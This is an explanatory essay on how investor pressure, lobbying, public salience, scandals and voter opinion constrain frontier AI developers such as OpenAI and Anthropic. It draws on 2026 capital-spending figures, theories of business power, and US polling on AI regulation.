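# How Public Opinion and Government Funding Constrain Private Control over AGI Development

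## Who builds and pays for advanced AI, and the dispute over who controls it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions vary, and the choice sometimes has financial consequences. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, points out that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could create $100 billion in profits.

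Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok), Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Cost determines who can attempt to train a frontier model. These companies get most of their money from private sources, and no government runs them. Some argue that they will therefore decide how advanced AI develops, whatever the public thinks. Others argue that voters, local communities and public money still limit what the companies can do.

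### What a frontier model needs, and who pays for it

To train a model, engineers run vast amounts of text, images and other data through thousands of specialized chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The finished model also runs on chips every time someone uses it. A developer therefore needs chips, data centers to hold them, electricity and skilled staff.

Most of the money goes to chips and the equipment around them. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally by an independent analyst, servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and data centers made up the other 35%. The buildings have useful lives of seven to forty years, but the servers last only about six, so a developer has to keep paying for computing power and keeps needing outside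 money to do it.

Some developers own their data centers and others rent. OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on cloud companies, which build the centers and sell computing time. Oracle is building data centers for OpenAI and Meta, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within twelve months, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Commitments on that scale make sense only if the company keeps growing very fast or keeps finding investors who believe it will.

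Developers and the owners of the data centers they rent also pay for electricity, but money does not always get them connected to the grid quickly. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), an Italian account of a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's, says a connection takes years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs. Several American projects are therefore trying to generate their own power. Key4biz also warns that part of the cost may fall on people who never use the services.

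AI companies also have to pay high salaries. After OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, The Conversation traced the company's structure to this problem. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit but could not match the pay and stock options at Google and Facebook, so in 2019 it created a profit-making arm. Microsoft invested $1 billion, and by 2023 had raised its investment to $13 billion. The need to pay for staff and computing thus changed who had a claim on the company, well before regulators became involved.

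The scale of AI development is usually measured by capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. After the first-quarter earnings reports, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion in planned 2026 capital expenditure by Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The company guidance that Fitzgerald records has changed only slightly since then.

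| Company | Guidance in January | Guidance in July | Guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | over $640bn | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) calculates that the total for the year could reach $828 billion, including up to $88 billion from SpaceX. These sums include Amazon's spending outside its cloud business and cloud capacity that ordinary business customers will use, so they do not measure the cost of AGI. Adding Anthropic's $895 billion to them would probably count some data centers twice.

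Most of the big companies can no longer pay for construction out of their own earnings. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that all five except Microsoft spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November. It raised a further $26 billion privately from a group including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Some of these investors also sell Anthropic its chips and computing time, and Google competes with it.

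AI developers already answer to their investors. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a Bank of America survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Moody's analysts think higher borrowing costs could eventually slow the weaker companies. But bondholders want a return, so their influence is a poor substitute for that of voters who want safety or a quieter neighborhood. If spending falls in 2027, it will matter a good deal whether investors or voters caused it.

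### The two views

In an essay for Project Syndicate (2024), Katharina Pistor, a legal scholar at Columbia University, set out the view that firms control advanced AI. She was responding to Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of a California bill to hold developers accountable for "critical harm", such as help with weapons of mass destruction or damage of at least $500 million. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Google and other companies had lobbied against it.

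Pistor discusses the veto alongside AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind built AlphaFold on data that publicly funded scientists had compiled over many years, and it holds patents on the system. She argues that these patents give the company the final say over its use. In her account, governments pay for the science and provide the patents and trade-secret law that make it profitable but ask for no control in return, and the public bears any costs that follow.

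Pistor describes officials giving control away, but AI Now assigns them a more active part and says they want the companies to win. It calls the US government the "chief enabler" of the race to AGI under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, through investment, executive authority and a refusal to regulate.

Writers who think the public still constrains AI companies tend to start with data centers. The investment strategist Grace Peters (2026), in *استمرار التشاؤم تجاه أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي غير مبرر*, a column arguing that continued gloom about AI shares is unjustified, takes the US midterm elections of November 2026 as proof of growing opposition to data centers. She expects a temporary freeze on some projects and extra conditions on more of them. Key4biz reads the same vote as a demand for stricter regulation and more local say, which may not stop construction but will limit it. Peters is concerned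 with investment returns and has no obvious reason to exaggerate voters' influence. Still, both sources were writing within weeks of the vote and could only forecast how officials and companies would respond.

The Conversation's article is as pessimistic as Pistor about the influence of big corporations, but it concludes that governments could change this by regulating and by funding AI research themselves, especially on safety and transparency. This proposal would require far more computing power than public researchers now have, and it doesn't show that public funding already limits anyone.

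The two camps disagree less than they seem to about what governments could do. Pistor's complaint makes sense only if the public holds something the companies need, which she identifies as research, data and legal protection. A government that can speed the companies up with investment and executive orders, as AI Now describes, could also attach terms to its help. The camps mainly disagree about whether governments will ever use these powers against the companies' wishes, and neither one veto in 2024 nor one election is enough evidence to settle that.

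The belief that AGI is inevitable can influence who controls it. If a rival will build AGI when one company holds back, a legislator who imposes limits gives something up and gets nothing. AI Now argues that this belief gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) looked for the same idea in two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He finds that both men disclaim the role of prophet while predicting the future, and present AGI as the next step in human history. Both also admit to risks, but within a hopeful story in which companies like theirs are indispensable. Neither essay mentions the possibility of a slower path or of other institutions taking the lead.

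Barkett studied two texts and did not test whether they persuaded readers, so their effect on policy remains a plausible guess. The essays are also dated. In September 2026 Amodei published another, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which urged the industry to slow down. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes him on how much good an extra year or two might do. He evidently thinks the pace is a choice, but who gets to make it is a separate question. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, A News reports, he promised that the company would take as long as safety required and would not "bend to either business or political pressure". Many people would welcome that promise, but it leaves the decision with Anthropic.

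### Six decisions

"Control over AGI development" is too large a phrase to test. It covers at least six decisions, and different people can have the upper hand in each:

1. How fast to train: how much computing power a developer puts into its next model, and how soon it starts.
2. Where to build the data centers.
3. What to release. A developer can withhold a model from the public and still put it to work inside the company, a practice known as internal deployment.
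4. Who may use a model, and for what. Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon in 2026 over military use, which Moran mentions, was a fight about this.
5. Who owns the company.
6. Who receives the gains, whether through profits, wages, lower prices or taxes.

A limit on one part of AI development may not affect the others. A county that rejects a data center limits where the developer can build, but the developer may still train the same model on the same date with chips in the next state. A ban on releasing a dangerous model would not stop the developer from using that model to write code for its successor, unless the ban also covered internal use.

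A limit on one decision can affect another in ways the limit's supporters would dislike. Writing about the midterms, Peters points out that existing data centers become more valuable as new ones become harder to build, and that the largest cloud companies own many of the existing ones. Voters who block construction could therefore slow the industry while enriching its largest companies.

Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for retail (individual) investors. The whole offering came to about 5.8% of Anthropic's equity, according to A News, so the retail portion was at most about 1.2% of the company. This lets small investors share in the gains but gives them almost no say in what Anthropic trains.

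### What counts as a constraint

A constraint, in the sense that matters for this dispute, is a condition that makes a developer do something other than what it would otherwise have done. It can work in four grades:

- Stop: the developer gives up the project, release or use altogether.
- Delay: it goes ahead, but later than it planned.
- Move: it does the same thing somewhere else, or through another company.
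- Add conditions: it goes ahead on time and in place, but on terms it would not have chosen, such as paying for new power lines or letting outsiders test a model first.

The order is only a rough guide to importance. Delaying a developer's largest training run by a year could matter more than cancelling a minor data center. Conditions range from filling in a form to meeting a demand so expensive that the company abandons the project, in which case the condition amounts to a stop. A move is the hardest to score, because the town that objected gets what it wanted while total computing power may be unchanged.

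A poll majority is not yet a constraint by this standard. Respondents may dislike AI and still vote based on rent or immigration, and even those who do vote based on AI need an official with the authority and will to act. Anthropic's share sale, for example, went ahead despite public anxiety that the technology threatens lives and livelihoods, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). Moran reports that the shares sold for $83 each, above the $70 to $78 the company had projected.

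A law does not by itself show that the government has constrained AI companies. It may require only what the companies were already doing, set a threshold so high that no current model meets it, or go unenforced because the legislature provided no staff. A lawsuit is also weak evidence of constraint until a judge rules or a defendant changes course. Moran notes that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic, accusing it and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. The filing alone does not show that any of these developers has trained, released or sold anything differently.

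Companies can spend less than planned for reasons other than public resistance. Between July and October, Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that the company's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed lower-than-expected spending in the latest quarter to late deliveries of capacity from other companies and said that demand still exceeded supply. If her explanation is right, supplier delays rather than public resistance held back that quarter's spending.

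Observers can also miss real constraints, because the most effective ones may leave no record. A company that expects a county to refuse its data center may never apply, and a developer that expects a prosecution may never build the product. Companies also have reasons to blame regulators for commercial decisions and to present a forced retreat as their own good judgment. The best evidence is therefore a plan on record before the pressure began, a different course afterwards, and some reason to think that money, chips or a change of strategy would not have produced the same result.

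## Why business often prevails, and when public attention overcomes it

If a government expects companies to punish it for a rule, it may never propose the rule, and the conflict will leave no trace in the records. Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, based an influential account of business power on this possibility in *Politics and Markets* (1977).

### Fear of lost investment

In a market economy, private companies decide where to build and how many people to hire. Governments depend on those decisions because jobs and growth bring in taxes and keep voters content. Lindblom argued that business therefore holds a "privileged position", meaning that officials look after its needs without being asked. Political scientists call this influence structural power. *Beyond formal politics* (Heinrich, 2024) quotes Lindblom's later name for the mechanism, an "automatic punishing recoil".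 If a rule cuts expected profits, companies invest less, unemployment rises and voters blame the government, even though no executive set out to punish anyone. Officials who see this coming drop the rule.

The sociologist Fred Block reached a similar conclusion in an essay of the same year, *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. He argued that officials protect investors' confidence, even if no capitalist has a political plan, because tax revenue and the officials' own popularity depend on it. In a war or a deep depression, he added, officials have less reason to fear a fall in investment and can push through reforms they would otherwise avoid.

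Suppose a governor is considering a bill that would make AI developers pay for outside safety tests. Nobody from the industry has called her, but she is counting on taxes from three data centers under construction, and she knows that the next state would like them. She drops the bill, and the lobbying records contain no trace of the industry's influence on her decision.

Critics of Lindblom's automatic version, whom Heinrich cites, reply that the governor has to believe the data centers will leave, or expect her voters to believe it. Companies therefore usually have to voice the threat, and doing so does not always work. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen 2021) compares two European campaigns. Swiss business leaders warned that a higher inheritance tax would drive investment away, and voters soundly rejected the tax. Large British companies gave similar warnings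 before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, but their opponents called the warnings "Project Fear" and won.

Structural power also differs from company to company. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) discusses Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks but kept making deals with German carmakers. The country's growth depended on the carmakers, which in turn depended on the government.

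With so much money going into data centers, AI developers and their cloud partners look more like the carmakers than the banks. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann, 2026), Oxford political scientist Pepper Culpepper says that American politicians hesitate to regulate AI partly because the economy depends so heavily on this investment. But the companies need land, electricity and permits, which gives governments bargaining power. Data centers are also much harder to relocate once construction is underway.

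Consumers can add to a company's structural power. Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen, another political scientist, argue that politicians avoid antagonizing Amazon or Uber because people rely on their services in daily life. Politicians could come to treat chatbot companies the same way, though people can switch chatbots more easily than they can replace a delivery service that depends on Amazon's warehouses.

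### Lobbying, capture and the choice of questions

Companies also have instrumental power, which they gain by lobbying, donating to campaigns and hiring former officials. Critics worry most about regulatory capture, which *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes good rules that companies lobbied for and bad rules that officials wrote without industry influence.

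Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts were mostly American and included a congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

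Agenda-setting, or steering officials toward some problems and solutions and away from others, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Ten interviews covered the use of research funding and computing power to influence academics, and nine covered how companies withhold information or release it selectively. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were already important.

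Interviewees said that companies set the agenda by, for example, telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China, and by offering their own voluntary safety policies as a template for the law. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they have the best numbers. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

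In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory of capture, established companies seek strict rules to keep competitors out. Most of Wei's interviewees worried instead that AI companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, and one of them, a think-tank executive, doubted that this was happening, since developers had not yet turned AI into a successful business. Given Anthropic's revenue in 2026, that reason no longer holds.

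Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. Their answers are evidence of what well-placed people noticed in early 2024, before any of the governments they discussed was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, but they do not measure how much any of these activities changed a law. Industry investment in legislators' districts, the channel closest to Lindblom's theory, did not come up. It may matter little in AI, or officials may respond to it so routinely that nobody thinks of it as influence, in which case interviews are a poor way to find it.

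Heinrich studies an earlier stage, before there is a bill to lobby on. She argues that companies have "epistemic" power when their public communication affects which issues people notice, what counts as a problem and which solutions seem reasonable. Her example is BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. Much of the money it manages tracks stock indexes, so it can't easily threaten to sell, and it lobbies far less than earlier financial giants did. Yet it has promoted the idea that countries need private capital to build infrastructure and cut carbon emissions, and its size ensures that journalists and politicians pay attention.

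It is hard to tell whether BlackRock persuaded officials or they already agreed, since officials short of money had their own reasons to like its message. But the concept fits the essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei that Barkett examined. Lobbyists do not need to oppose a slower path if officials never consider it.

### Quiet politics and loud politics

Culpepper's theory explains when these advantages stop being enough. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he argued that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (quoted in Morgan and Ibsen). Salience is how much voters care about an issue, whichever side they take. When few people are paying attention, officials need companies' expertise and gain little by opposing them. Once many people are paying attention, companies become one of several groups with influence, and a politician who sides with them may lose an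 election over it.

Public attention can take years to overcome business opposition, as it did over executive pay in Switzerland. After the national airline, Swissair, collapsed in 2001, people learned how much its managers had earned. Campaigners launched a popular initiative on executive pay in 2006 and collected the required 100,000 signatures. Business opposed the measure, but 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013.

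Mark Smith, an American political scientist, found something similar in the United States. He studied 2,364 issues over four decades on which most businesses agreed and the US Chamber of Commerce, the main national business lobby, took a public position. According to *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), he calculated how often the Chamber got its way in Congress each year and compared that rate with factors including the public mood and the balance between the parties. In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Smith concluded that the Chamber tended to lose when public opinion was against it. The Chamber won fairly often overall, but this may be weak evidence of its influence because a lobby can choose fights it expects to win.

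By 2021 Culpepper thought that some of business's quiet advantages had weakened. Populist parties attack experts and elites, so expertise and connections help a company less. Business associations are divided, and individual companies, especially the technology giants, now do more of their own political work, which gives governments a chance to play them off against one another. After the financial crisis, once it was clear that the British government would impose tough reforms on large banks, each bank stopped defending the industry and fought for itself. AI developers, who compete for the same customers and disagree in public about safety, may be just as easy to divide.

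Culpepper also saw two reasons for pessimism. The first was that the structural power of business had become more important. The second was that public attention constrains politicians only if people get roughly the same news, and they increasingly do not. An audience split between two sets of media may be angry without agreeing on what happened.

Loud political fights over some issues can also leave quiet politics on others undisturbed. While Orbán fought publicly over immigration and culture, his government's bargains with multinational manufacturers continued out of view. Similarly, officials could argue furiously in public about data centers while developers and a few agencies settle how fast to train the next AI model.

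### Do average citizens count?

If Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page are right, average Americans have far less influence than even Culpepper supposes. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about whether people favored specific changes in federal policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with median incomes and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they treated as a stand-in for the economic elite.

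They also counted powerful interest groups on each side, giving half weight to those that were only "somewhat" for or against:

Net alignment = ln(strongly for + ½ somewhat for + 1) − ln(strongly against + ½ somewhat against + 1)

Because of the logarithm (ln), an eleventh ally adds less than a second ally does. Gilens and Page then put all three measures into one statistical model to estimate how much each mattered with the other two held at neutral.

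| Whose support varies | Chance of adoption when support is low | Chance when support is high |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | about 30% | about 30% |
| Affluent citizens | 18% (one in five in favor) | 45% (four in five in favor) |
| Interest groups | 16% (five strongly opposed, none in favor) | 47% (strongly in favor) |

Gilens and Page estimated the effects on policy, on a common scale, as .01 for average citizens, .21 for the affluent and .16 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

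The word "independent" matters because average and affluent citizens often wanted the same things, so average citizens often got what they wanted. The model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. The "elite" were households with incomes of about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, who are comfortable but unlikely to own AI companies.

The study cannot settle whether Culpepper is right, because its model did not measure salience. The 1,779 proposals were probably more salient than most policy, since pollsters tend to ask about matters that people have heard of, but a proposal that decided an election counted the same as one that voters quickly forgot.

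Peter Enns, another political scientist, has since criticized the statistics behind this line of research. *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (Gelman, 2026) includes an exchange with him. Enns mainly criticizes Gilens's earlier work, which covered only proposals on which income groups disagreed. He says this restriction produced Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each of several groups disappears in the combined data.

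A reader's comment under Gelman's post uses invented numbers to show how such a choice of cases can hide a group's influence. In the example, a government gives the poor and the rich equal weight, so a proposal's chance of adoption equals its average support across the two groups. One proposal has 20% support in both groups and another has 80% in both, so their chances of adoption are 20% and 80%. The groups disagree on two other proposals. The first has the support of 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich, and the second has the support of 70% of the poor and 30% of the rich. Both average 50% support, so each has a 50% chance of adoption. A researcher who keeps only these two proposals will find that neither group's support makes a difference, even though the government responds to both.

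The criticism does not automatically apply to the 2014 model, which used all 1,779 proposals, although Enns says other common methods can be just as misleading. He also found that proposals were more likely to pass when the affluent liked them more than other groups did. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia, thinks this finding leaves the usual political conclusion largely intact, because most people who say the rich rule mean that the rich have more influence, not that everyone else has none. Enns doubts that the pattern shows any advantage for the affluent, because officials rarely know how much two income groups differ on a bill.

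Enns seems to be right on the narrow point. Majority support for AI rules does not guarantee a law, but Gilens and Page do not prove that it has no effect.

### How a scandal changes the odds

In *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), Culpepper and Taeku Lee, a political scientist at Harvard, try to explain how an issue becomes salient. They start from what they call latent opinion, a discontent that ordinary polls and elections do not bring out. A corporate scandal brings it out by giving millions of people the same simple story of wrongdoing at the same time. Angry people can then see that others are angry too, and so can politicians.

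Public anger leads to a law only when someone has a proposal ready and persists in pushing it through. Culpepper and Lee call such people policy entrepreneurs. In 2010 Senator Carl Levin subpoenaed the emails of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which handed over about two million because, Culpepper says, it believed nobody would read them. Levin's staff read them and found employees disparaging investments that the bank was selling to its own clients. Republicans still disliked the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill then before Congress, but they did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television, and their resistance collapsed within days.

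Culpepper and Lee surveyed nearly 70,000 people over almost a decade. In experiments in six countries, they gave some respondents published articles about corporate scandals and compared their views with those of people who had not read them. Readers of the articles consistently became more supportive of regulating companies. Stories about individual victims mostly made little difference, though Lee had expected them to be especially effective.

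These experiments show that a story can change opinions. To show that it can change laws, Culpepper and Lee rely on history, and several of their cases concern technology companies:

- In 2013 Google and others were weakening a European privacy bill when Edward Snowden revealed how American and British intelligence agencies obtained data from technology companies. The bill became the General Data Protection Regulation, which Culpepper calls the world's toughest privacy law at the time. A similar effort in Washington died, partly because the Obama administration was itself responsible for the surveillance and partly because it consulted the companies so closely.
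- In 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on nearly 90 million Facebook users. Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg but passed no privacy law. In California, a property developer named Alastair Mactaggart was already collecting signatures for a privacy referendum, and legislators hurried to pass their own version so that they could amend it later.

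Mactaggart's next move shows why the book emphasizes tenacity. When companies tried to weaken the California law, he put a second measure on the ballot in 2020 that let legislators strengthen the rules but not weaken them. About 56% of voters approved it. The companies then turned to other states, and Culpepper says Amazon wrote the bill that became Virginia's law.

The privacy cases show fairly convincingly that public anger can change the law over the objections of very rich companies. They provide less evidence of how far Facebook or Google then changed their products, which is the harder test of whether public anger constrains them. The gains can also be temporary. Congress loosened Dodd-Frank in 2018, and Silicon Valley Bank, which it had exempted from some requirements, failed in 2023. Culpepper told Gultasli, in *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*,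 that scandals are "temporary punctuations" in a long period of business dominance.

Some scandals achieve little. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, most Americans of both parties agreed that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was guilty of fraud. But left-leaning media blamed weak regulation, right-leaning media blamed a dishonest man who gave money to Democrats, and their audiences agreed with them. Reports in 2015 that ExxonMobil's scientists had accurately predicted global warming decades earlier made Europeans, but not Republicans, more favorable to climate regulation. Lee concedes that the average effect of all scandals might be small. He and Culpepper studied when scandals can produce reform, so we cannot infer from their successful cases how often scandals do.

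Culpepper expects AI to fit the pattern. He says majorities on the left and right want more regulation and politicians are ignoring them. He thinks a military system going wrong, or a financial crash after investors lose faith in AI companies, could be the trigger, and he is confident that "big AI regulation" will follow. His own examples of scandals that didn't lead to regulation suggest more caution. If Americans come to see one AI company as Democratic and another as Republican, a disaster at either could fail to bring regulation, as FTX's collapse did.

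### How much attention is enough

The claim that business power falls as salience rises does not specify when a politician should change sides. An example with invented numbers shows what that depends on. In a congressional district of 200,000 voters, some would switch their vote over AI, and they favor regulation 70 to 30. If the member of Congress backs regulation, industry advertising will move 8,000 votes against the member.

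If 5% of voters would switch, that is 10,000 people. Support for regulation gains her 7,000 of them and loses her 3,000, for a net gain of 4,000. The advertising costs her 8,000, so she ends up 4,000 votes worse off. If 15% would switch, regulation is worth 12,000 votes and she comes out 4,000 ahead. The break-even is 10%:

Break-even share = votes moved by advertising ÷ (voters × margin among switchers) = 8,000 ÷ (200,000 × 0.4) = 10%

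In the winning case, more people in the district care enough about AI to vote on it, though their opinions about it are the same as in the losing case. She could not tell which case she is in from a poll that shows 70% support for regulation. She might not even be able to tell how the switchers split, because people who oppose regulation may care about it more.

If the companies respond by doubling the effect of their advertising to 16,000 votes, the break-even rises to 20%. It also rises to 20% if the advertising's effect doesn't change but the switchers split only 60 to 40.

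The example leaves out several things that usually help business. Even if most members of Congress support regulation, a determined minority can block a bill at a veto point such as the Senate filibuster. Voters also weigh AI against other issues. The example also ignores lost investment. If a developer cancels a local data center in response and the legislator loses another 4,000 votes over the lost jobs, the break-even rises from 10% to 15%. Her fear of this has the same effect, even if the developer never intended to cancel.

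### What attention produces

The example also treats "regulation" as one thing that a politician is either for or against. In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks people who put their hopes in public attention make this mistake. He expects that once an AI issue becomes prominent, people will blame AI for whatever already bothers them. If unemployment rises for some other reason, they will blame AI for that too. He expects policy to then follow the economy and the national mood more closely than anything AI systems do.

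Leicht grants that public attention is good at blocking policies. The coalition that defeated attempts to bar states from making AI rules ranged from Nashville artists to people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. Its members only had to agree on what they opposed, and they divided when they had to say what they wanted. Leicht harshly criticizes the AI bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he regards as the sort of imprecise proposal that loud politics produces.

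Leicht thinks some policies need public attention. Large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs, for example, could never pass without public pressure, and he advises its supporters to prepare good proposals before the public gets angry. But he would keep safety rules for the most advanced models away from public attention for as long as possible, because a small error can reverse their effect. A heavy-handed rule on releasing models could lead developers to use them mainly internally, where the public has even less influence.

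One objection to making policy out of public view is that companies do best there, as Culpepper argued and Wei's interviewees described. Leicht replies that supporters of regulation now have money and good access in Washington, and that industry should compromise with them because it will face much harsher rules if it waits until the public loses patience.

That is a fair reply, but it concedes that the companies would be compromising because they fear what voters might do. Leicht's quiet negotiators would therefore get their leverage from the public attention he wants to postpone.

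He admits that he loses sleep over whether all this is democratic. He answers that elected representatives may try to solve a problem during their term and let voters judge the result. That is a reasonable account of representative government, as long as voters can find out what their representatives decided and who took part in the decision.

### What each theory predicts for AI

| If this is the main influence | What to expect | What would count against it |
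|---|---|---|
| Structural power | Officials soften rules before anyone lobbies, most of all where growth depends on AI investment | A state that depends on AI investment imposes a costly rule anyway |
| Instrumental power | Laws pass, but their thresholds, exemptions and enforcement budgets move toward what companies requested | Companies spend heavily and still lose on the technical details |
| Epistemic power | Officials debate the risks and remedies that companies put forward | The public forces an issue onto the agenda that companies had played down |
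| Salience | Limits on visible things such as data centers, and few on training speed or internal deployment | Officials ignore an AI issue that is costing them elections |
| Scandal | Little change until a shocking event, then a quick law where someone has a bill ready, then slow erosion | A scandal angers both parties' voters, a bill is ready and nothing passes |
| Leicht's volatility | Public anger blocks proposals more easily than it produces workable rules | A loud campaign produces a precise rule that lasts |

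Several of these theories often predict that nothing will happen, but the order of events can help distinguish them. If a sponsor withdraws an AI bill before the industry has reacted, and mentions jobs, Lindblom's theory explains the outcome best. If the bill survives until a committee adopts a lobbyist's definition of "frontier model", instrumental power is the best explanation. If a bill has voters' attention and majority support but dies in a filibuster, the Senate's rules may explain its failure better than the companies' power does.

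## What voters want from AI policy, and how far it decides their votes

In many polls in 2026, Americans gave mostly consistent answers about what they want from AI policy. It is much harder to find out whether AI changes anyone's vote, even after a midterm election in which AI campaign groups spent more than $100 million and dozens of winning candidates had campaigned against the technology industry.

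### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Americans became more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026, though the share who appear negative depends on which answers a poll offers. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a yearly study with Bentley University, 39% of adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% who said so in 2023. Only 9% said it does more good than harm, and the other 52% said it does equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports no such middle group. In its survey of 1,397 adults between March 19 and 23, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% a year earlier.

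Most people also want the government to do more. Seventy-four percent told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 13% said it was. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a national survey in which 65% said the government had done "too little", as did majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered the survey in mid-May. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters from May 15 to 18, 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Asked which goal should take priority, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation.

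People can easily say yes to general questions like these. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked instead about specific proposals, most of them taken from bills in Congress. *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 80% of Americans favored a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce rules, and 78% wanted new AI programs to pass a government test before making decisions about matters such as hiring or insurance claims. In nearly all of the 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts the program surveyed, each proposal had two-thirds support in both parties. But these proposals mostly concern how organizations use AI, and a developer could comply with them without delaying the training of its next model.

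People want this regulation but do not trust the government to provide it. In a Pew Research Center study described in the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*, 67% of respondents had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI. Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a poll of 1,001 registered voters from December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

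That split may explain why younger people dislike AI but are less likely than older voters to call regulation urgent. They may not expect much help from Washington. Gallup found them unusually hostile to AI, with 47% of adults under 30 saying it does more harm than good. Yet in Fox's May poll, 69% of younger voters called regulation urgent, compared with 84% of voters over 65. In Fox's December poll, younger voters leaned toward letting the industry monitor its own products.

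In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's AI Index Report for 2025, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos interviewed people online, so its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the population, and some respondents may have been careful about what they said. In any case, Chinese citizens can't vote out their national leaders over AI, so any limits on China's developers don't come through elections.

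Rivalry with China is also a weaker argument with American voters than with American officials. Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control* covers an autumn poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Just under half said the same about competing with China.

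### How wording changes the answer

Some of the most detailed polls come from organizations that want a particular result. The AI Policy Institute both polls and campaigns on AI. Its *New Polling* (2026) describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public, in more urgent terms than a neutral pollster would use. Demand Progress, a progressive group, polls on state AI laws while leading a coalition to protect them. Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg, Pew and AP-NORC do not campaign for AI rules, and Fox hires one Democratic and one Republican firm to run its polls jointly.

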